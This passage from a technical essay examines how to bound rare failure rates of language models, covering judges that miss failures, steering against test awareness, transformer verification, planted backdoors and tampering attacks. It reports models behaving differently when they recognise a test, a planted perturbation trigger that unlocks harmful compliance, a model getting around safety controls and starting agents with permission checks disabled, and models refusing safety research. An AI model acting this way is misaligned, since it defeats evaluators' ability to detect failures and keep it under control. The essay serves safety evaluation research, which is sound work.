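People can remove most false alarms by reading the 1,010 flagged outputs, but missed failures are hidden among almost ten million unflagged outputs, too many to read. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, the limit after n trials without a flag is 3/(sn). Estimating s requires examples of the failures in question. If the judge never recognises a kind of failure, s is zero and there is no limit. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because a missed failure adds nothing to the estimate, however often the steered model produces it.

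An audit by Schwarzer and Niekum shows that a convenient way of detecting failures can miss many of them. They instructed models never to reveal a password, and scored each prompt by the probability that the first token of the answer would be the password. They also sampled 8,064 longer answers from one model before fine-tuning it. The model leaked the password in 388 of these answers, and in 170 of those 388 (44%), the password appeared only after the first token.

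Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that a judge doesn't recognise, in which case the judge would miss the failures that matter most.

### Agents and long conversations

Many language models now work as agents, which take a series of actions using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Small chances of failure add up over a long task. If each of 1,000 steps has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the task has about a one-in-1,000 chance of failure. A judge may also have to read the entire record, because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

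The inputs are also harder to sample because, after the first step, each one depends on what the model has already done and on how users, websites and other programs respond. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to conversations. The importance weight becomes a product over all the model's turns, and a simulated user supplies the replies. They tested neither this nor a similar extension to models that write out their reasoning before answering.

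An estimate from simulated conversations applies to the simulated user. If real users are 1.5 times as likely as the simulator to give each reply in a 20-reply conversation, the whole conversation is about 3,300 times as likely in deployment. The M in the shift bound can therefore grow exponentially with conversation length.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it fails only when nothing suggests a test, adding more prompts that it recognises as tests won't reveal the failure. Evaluators have responded by steering the model's activations. They find a direction that represents being tested by comparing activations on text about testing with activations on text about real use. They then suppress that direction during the test and measure whether the model behaves worse.

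Reweighting the steered model's answers, as in importance sampling, would only recover the behaviour of a model that recognises the test. The evaluator instead uses the steered model's answers to estimate how the original model behaves in deployment, and has no weights to correct for any difference between the two.

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model whose deployment behaviour they knew. They had trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made the model write code in tests as it would in deployment, even though the researchers had computed the steering direction before this training. This is good evidence that steering can work, though type hints are a common behaviour and the researchers knew what to look for.

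Anthropic has used such steering in safety tests of its Claude models. In April 2026, it published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, suppressing directions related to testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful instructions from developers, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* describes a similar rise in cooperation with misuse for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

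Later results vary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but saw only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that steering against awareness of being graded changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect varied across other developers' models, and that steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks.

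A rise in misbehaviour under steering doesn't prove that the model's awareness of the test was suppressing that misbehaviour. Gu and colleagues showed that random noise can also overcome refusals. gentic.news reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applied Anthropic's technique to the model GLM-5 in a scenario where it could commit blackmail. Directions unrelated to testing changed the blackmail rate as much as the test-awareness directions did.

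Strong steering can also hide failures. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some layers and steering strengths, and a judge would normally count an empty answer as safe.

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In some transcripts, the translations indicated that the model had identified the environment as fake and the request as a test of whether it would refuse, yet it complied. Removing awareness might therefore lower some failure rates and raise others. These transcripts can't show how common either effect is, because Anthropic selected them from conversations that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model.

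To get an upper limit on the deployment failure rate from a steering test, an evaluator would have to show that the steered model fails on test inputs at least as often as the original model fails in deployment. The limit of 3/n from n steered trials without a failure would then also apply to deployment. None of these steering results shows this or includes an upper limit on a deployment failure rate.

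More realistic tests avoid some of the problems of steering. When UK AISI ran real deployment tasks through its simulated environment, models couldn't reliably tell them from the original deployment data. Models could still somewhat recognise scenarios designed to test safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models, but two of the models often refused to take part in such research. Refusals provide little evidence about sabotage, so there were fewer useful trials than tasks.

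The Mythos 5.1 card includes 95% confidence intervals for average scores on about 4,100 automated investigations. These intervals account for variation among the investigations but not for differences between the investigations and deployment. The card also reports that, in real use inside the company, monitoring caught the model getting around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

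That observed rate excludes whatever the monitoring missed, so it is not an upper limit on the true rate. It is also a rate per completion. If a typical task took 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of tasks. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words, and raised its rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

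## What does a search that finds no failure show?

Suppose an evaluator searches at every layer, from many starting points, for activation perturbations that make a model fail, and finds none. The searched region may still contain failures that the search missed. Only a proof can rule these out, so a proof and a search that finds no failure support different claims about the failure probability p.

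### Searching and proving

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs try to decide whether any input in a given region breaks a given rule. A program earns 10 points for either a correct proof that no input does or a correct counterexample. It earns nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A gradient search could earn points for counterexamples but not for proofs, however long it ran.

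Some of the contest's problems show how much a search can miss. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that ordinary gradient searches struggle to find. Without known counterexamples, a faulty verifier might claim a false proof that nobody could refute. Another benchmark, of small vision transformers, excludes images on which 1,000 restarts of a 100-step gradient search found a counterexample, as well as images that a simple proof method could verify. For the remaining images, a thousand unsuccessful searches had left open whether a counterexample existed.

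Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so even a proof may not hold for inputs extremely close to a failure. This matters for language models, which often run at low precision.

### What verifiers can prove about transformers

Bound propagation is a common way to prove that a region contains no failures. The verifier starts with the range of values that each input number can take. It then calculates a range that is sure to contain each number in the next layer, and continues to the output. If even the worst output in the final range is acceptable, the whole region is free of failures. The verifier won't miss a real failure, but it may report a possible one where none exists, because the ranges include combinations of values that can't occur together.

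Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary. Suppose x lies between q₁ and q₂, and y lies between k₁ and k₂. Neither x - q₁ nor k₂ - y can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Rearranging gives a flat upper bound on xy:

xy ≤ k₂x + q₁y - q₁k₂

If x and y both range from -1 to 1, this becomes xy ≤ x - y + 1. The bound is exact when both are 1, but when x is 1 and y is -1, it gives 3, although the true product is -1. Swapping x and y gives another bound, xy ≤ y - x + 1, which is exact at that point but gives 3 when x is -1 and y is 1. Taking the lower of the two bounds at every point would be more accurate, but the result would no longer be flat, and the number of cases to track would grow exponentially through the layers.

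In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two bounds into a single, tighter flat one. They tested the method on ten transformers, including the compact language model TinyBERT, that classify the sentiment of a sentence and don't generate text. The proofs cover small changes to the vectors that represent chosen words. The method was more precise than the previous best on most of 1,400 tasks, though it was slower. They describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

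The networks in the contest's benchmarks are also much smaller than today's language models. Its vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In a benchmark on chatbot safety, a language model converts sentences into vectors, but the verifiers check only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. The contest does include an image network with 138 million parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter language model is almost 60 times larger.

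Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. On six image classifiers, a leading verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds per task. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that formal methods apply only to small networks so far, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

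### Turning a proof into an upper limit

Suppose verifiers do reach that scale, and an evaluator proves that a region R of activation space contains no failures. Let h be the activation that a random real input produces. A failure can then happen only if h lies outside R, so

p = P(failure and h in R) + P(failure and h outside R) ≤ P(h outside R)

This is the coverage bound. It doesn't matter how R is shaped, or whether real inputs could produce every activation in it.

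At temperature 1, no region is completely free of failures, because the model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. The evaluator would instead have to prove that the model fails with probability at most η from any activation in R. The coverage bound becomes

p ≤ η + P(h outside R)

The evaluator still has to estimate how often real activations fall outside R, for example by drawing n fresh inputs and checking whether their activations land in R. If they all do, the zero-failure bound puts the chance of landing outside at no more than 3/n, with 95% confidence. But n failure-free runs of the model would give the same bound on the failure rate without any proof. The inputs must be fresh because a sample of activations used to draw R is not evidence of how often other activations fall outside it.

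Each check can take less compute than a full test. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the answer has 800, and the judge is a similar model that reads both. A judged run then processes about 2,000 tokens. If R is defined halfway through the model's layers, checking a prompt takes half a pass over 200 tokens, or about a twentieth of the compute. With the compute for three million judged runs, the evaluator could check 60 million prompts and lower the limit from one in a million to one in 20 million, plus η.

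The region R doesn't have to contain every sampled activation. The evaluator can run the model on the prompts whose activations fall outside R and judge the answers. If 1% of 300 million prompts fell outside, the evaluator would judge about three million answers. If none were failures, the limit on the failure probability would be one in 100 million, plus η, at about a seventeenth of the cost of judging the answers to all 300 million prompts.

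The evaluator could also assume a shape for the distribution of activations instead of sampling more prompts. If whitened activations in 512 dimensions are Gaussian, all but one in a million lie within 26 units of the mean. Without that assumption, the evaluator knows only that their squared distance from the mean averages 512. At most a fraction 512/r² of them can then lie r or more units from the mean, so R would need a radius of about 22,600 to guarantee the same coverage. Almost all of the gain would therefore come from the Gaussian assumption.

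A proof of this kind could be more useful after release. The developer could check each query's activation and decline to answer if it falls outside R. The failure probability for each answered query would then be at most η, whatever users sent. A query containing the factors of RSA-2048 would be answered only if its activation fell inside R, where the proof applies.

Current proofs cover regions too small to make the coverage bound useful. The vision-transformer benchmark allows each colour value in an image to change by 1/255, the smallest possible step in a standard image file. A new photograph would almost never be that close to an old one. The chance of landing outside R would therefore be close to 1, and the bound would add nothing to ordinary testing.

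### A separate argument for each layer and position

A proof about one set of activations doesn't apply to another. Even if an evaluator proves that no perturbation up to a given size at layer 14 causes a failure, a perturbation of the same size at layer 10 can grow past that size by layer 14. R also has to include the activations at every token position, because the later layers use them all.

A region defined only at layer 14 is also insufficient for answers longer than one token. Each token the model generates is fed back in at the first layer, and the lower layers process it using their own activations for the prompt, which the region does not constrain. To cover a whole answer to a 200-token prompt, R would have to specify the prompt's activations at every layer up to the fourteenth. With 4,096 numbers per activation, that is more than 11 million numbers.

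The evaluator could instead prove something about each step, for example that the next token can't complete a failure while the current activations lie in R. To check this, the evaluator has to generate the whole answer and test every step, so the only compute saved is that of running the judge. Checking the prompt alone takes little compute, but it works best when the failure is a single token, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

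### Updating on a clean search

Without a proof, a clean search is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% belief that the model has a certain kind of failure, such as a hidden trigger that makes it fail nearly every time. If the search would find such a failure 90% of the time, its detection power is 90%. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with a failure present, and 0.9 without one. The updated belief in a failure is

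0.01/(0.01 + 0.9) = 1.1%

The table gives the updated belief for other values.

| Detection power | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The 1.1% is the probability that a failure of this kind exists, not an upper limit on p. If the trigger exists, it might appear in one query in a thousand or one in a trillion. A 95% Bayesian upper limit on how often this trigger causes failures would be zero, because the evaluator now assigns a 98.9% probability to there being no trigger. That zero would come mostly from the starting probability of 10%.

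To say something about frequency, the evaluator can combine the search with ordinary tests. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give a formula for software that works here too. Suppose the failure affects a share f of queries if it exists, the evaluator's belief that it exists is b, and T tests have all passed. The average failure probability is then

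f × b(1 - f)^T / (b(1 - f)^T + 1 - b)

For 10,000 clean tests and a belief of 10%, this average is largest, at about 4 in a million, when f is about one in 10,000. A much more common failure would probably have appeared in the tests, and a much rarer one would contribute less to the average. If a clean search has already lowered the belief to 1.1%, the largest value falls to about 4 in ten million, so a search with known power does add evidence to clean tests. But the average combines the case where the failure exists with the case where it doesn't. If the failure does exist at that rate, the true probability is about 250 times higher than 4 in ten million.

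Repeating a clean search lowers the belief further only if the repeat could find a trigger that the first search missed. Suppose the search has a power of 90% because it always finds nine of ten equally likely kinds of trigger and never finds the tenth. One clean search lowers the belief from 10% to 1.1%, but further repeats leave it there, because any remaining trigger must be of the tenth kind. Two clean searches that were independent, each with a power of 90%, would lower the belief to 0.1%.

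### Measuring detection power with planted failures

An evaluator can estimate detection power by training failures into copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. Ideally, the people running the search don't know which copies have a planted failure, what it is, or which layer to examine. Unaltered copies are useful too, because a search that flags every copy doesn't distinguish the ones with planted failures.

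The number of planted failures limits how precisely the evaluator can know the search's power. If a search finds 18 out of 20, the estimated power is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is only 72%. At 72% power, a clean search would lower a 10% belief that a failure exists to about 3%, rather than the 1.1% expected at 90% power. To show with 95% confidence that its power is at least 90%, the search would have to find 29 out of 29 planted failures. To show at least 99%, it would have to find 299 out of 299.

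These figures apply to failures like the planted ones. Bertolino and Strigini criticise a similar practice in software testing, where testers add artificial bugs to a program. These bugs are usually small changes to one or a few statements. In large, mature systems, many failures come from subtler problems that are hard to imitate, such as mismatches between modules. Two bugs can also mask each other, so together they cause failures less often than either would alone.

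Planted failures in language models may be easy to find for similar reasons. Researchers usually plant them by briefly giving the model extra training on a clear target, such as a keyword that switches off refusals. This may produce a single strong direction in activation space, which suits a gradient search. A failure that arose during ordinary training could instead depend on many weak signals. Developers also remove the failures they find, so those that remain are harder to find than average. Bertolino and Strigini describe this effect in debugging, which removes the most frequent failures first.

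Evaluators can plant harder failures on purpose, as SoundnessBench does. But cryptographic constructions can hide a trigger so well that no efficient search is expected to find it, even with full access to the model's weights. Detection power therefore can't be high for every possible failure, and an evaluator has to argue that a real failure is unlikely to be hidden that well.

### Do internal attacks cover attacks through text?

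A search that finds no failure would be stronger evidence if models that resist internal changes also resisted anything a user could type. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget hazardous biology. They measured how far each attack raised a model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. Five of the attacks used text, and six tampered with the model itself by perturbing its activations or token vectors, removing weights, or briefly training it further.

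The success of the activation attacks correlated with the success of the text attacks. The attacks that trained the model further were usually stronger than the text attacks. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private text attack from UK AISI, which most of the team had no access to, on 60 of the 65.

Those counts support using further training as a cautious substitute for unknown text attacks. They are weaker evidence about activation searches, for which Che and colleagues report a correlation but don't claim a cautious estimate. Nearly all of the 65 models are successive checkpoints from eight training methods applied to the same original model, so they aren't 65 independent tests. Even in this small set, the private text attack was stronger on five models.

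Clean results were also rare. The table gives test scores for the original model and the best checkpoint from three of the training methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

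Representation rerouting almost completely withstood the text attacks, but tampering restored most of the lost knowledge. A tampering test would therefore have flagged a model that was much safer against text attacks. The only method that largely withstood tampering produced a model that struggled to write fluently, so the experiment includes very few of the models an evaluator would most want to know about, those that are usable and also withstand tampering.

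Across the models, the text attacks' success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so five text attacks are far from five independent searches. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly with text attacks, so adding one provides more new information than adding another text attack. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case text results from 0.77 to 0.83.

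The results also depend on the task. Tampering success on the biology test only weakly predicted results on a different biology test from UK AISI. In a smaller experiment on nine models (eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply), further training again tended to beat the text attacks, but there was no clear evidence that the two kinds of attack were reliably correlated.

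### Models that pass ordinary tests but fail under perturbation

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, planted a weakness designed to escape ordinary tests. For each of three small safety-trained models, they chose a fixed vector for one middle layer, about 6% as long as a typical activation there. They trained each model to comply with harmful requests when they added the vector to that layer's activations, and to refuse them otherwise. Other terms in the training objective kept the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

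The altered models passed the ordinary tests. They refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals, and a set of standard jailbreak prompts showed no consistent difference. A probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, also couldn't distinguish the altered models from the originals. Jiang and colleagues then ran a 16-step gradient search at the altered layer, with the same size limit as the vector but without being given its direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

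| Model | Direct request, original | Direct request, altered | Search, original | Search, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 5% | 48% | 82% |

Random perturbations of the same size succeeded at most 12% of the time, so the search found something specific. This is good evidence that a search can reveal weaknesses that prompts and probes miss, but it is a limited measurement of detection power. An evaluator who raised an alarm whenever the search succeeded on more than half of the requests would catch all three altered models and flag none of the originals. But catching three out of three gives a 95% lower limit of only 37% on the detection rate, and the alarm threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results. The planted weakness was also a sensitivity to perturbations, which is what the search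 looks for, and the researchers knew which layer to attack.

Whether steering exposed the failure depended on the layer. Pushing the altered Gemma's activations along the known harmful direction at layer 13, by 6% of their typical length, raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. A push of that size did not have this effect at any other layer, so an evaluator who steered only at layer 12 would have found no failure.

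The table also shows that a model can be more vulnerable to perturbation than another and still fail less often in use. The altered Qwen was much more vulnerable to the search than the original, but it gave harmful answers to direct requests less than half as often.

Text prompts could partly exploit the weakness. On Llama, an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request succeeded on 52% of 25 requests to the altered model and 16% to the original. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. They tested four released safety-trained models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a significant difference between harmful and random directions, complying with 16 of 60 requests under the harmful direction and 8 of 60 under the random one.

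### The precedent in software testing

Software engineers have tried perturbing a program's internal states to strengthen the evidence from tests that find no failures. Hamlet and Voas (1993), in *Faults on Its Sleeve*, proposed adding evidence about how readily a program's faults would show up in testing, a property they called testability.

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain how to estimate it. For each location in the program, a tool makes three measurements:

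1. It runs the program on random inputs and records how often that location executes.
2. It alters the code there and records how often the program's internal data changes. If 345 of 1,000 executions differ, the estimate is 0.345.
3. It pauses the program just after that location, replaces one variable with a random value, and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3.

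Together, these measurements predict how often a fault at that location would make the program fail. Suppose they show that any fault, anywhere in the program, would cause a failure in at least one run in 1,000. If the program passes 3,000 random tests, the zero-failure bound limits its failure probability to about one in 1,000. The tests make failure rates above that level unlikely, and the perturbations make nonzero rates below it unlikely, so the failure rate is probably zero. Voas and Miller call this a "squeeze play".

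Hamlet and Voas gave the confidence that a program has no faults as 1 - (1 - h)^T, where h is the minimum failure rate and T is the number of clean tests. Here it is 95%. Bertolino and Strigini showed why this is not the probability that the program has no faults. If 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a test, all 200 perfect programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. Only 29% of the programs that pass are therefore perfect.

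In the software method, the effect of a perturbation means almost the opposite of what it means in an activation search. If a random change to a variable alters the program's output, that is reassuring, because a real fault would probably have shown up in testing too. If the change has no effect, testing could have missed a fault. By the same reasoning, the stable regions around a language model's activations, where small perturbations barely change the output, make tests that find no failure less convincing.

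Several assumptions behind the squeeze play fail for neural networks. Voas and Miller assume that the program has exactly one fault, equally likely to be at any location. A network's behaviour is spread across many weights, and no specification gives the correct value of any one of them, so a failure may have no location. Their first measurement is how often each location executes. In a program, a rare branch executes rarely, so the tester can see that a fault there could stay hidden. In most networks, nearly every weight takes part in every answer, including the weights that would recognise the factors of RSA-2048. The measurement would therefore be close to 100% even for a trigger that almost never appears, and it can't be used to set a minimum failure rate h.

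Random changes are also a poor substitute for real errors in a network. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, random perturbations rarely caused the failures that a directed search found easily. The squeeze play works only for a program that might have no faults, whereas a model sampled at temperature 1 always has some chance of giving a bad answer.

Even for conventional software, Bertolino and Strigini concluded that there was no trustworthy way to measure testability. They recommended improving the chance of noticing a fault without making the program more likely to fail, for example by checking its internal data for errors during tests. Checking for such errors in a language model would require knowing which activations count as errors.
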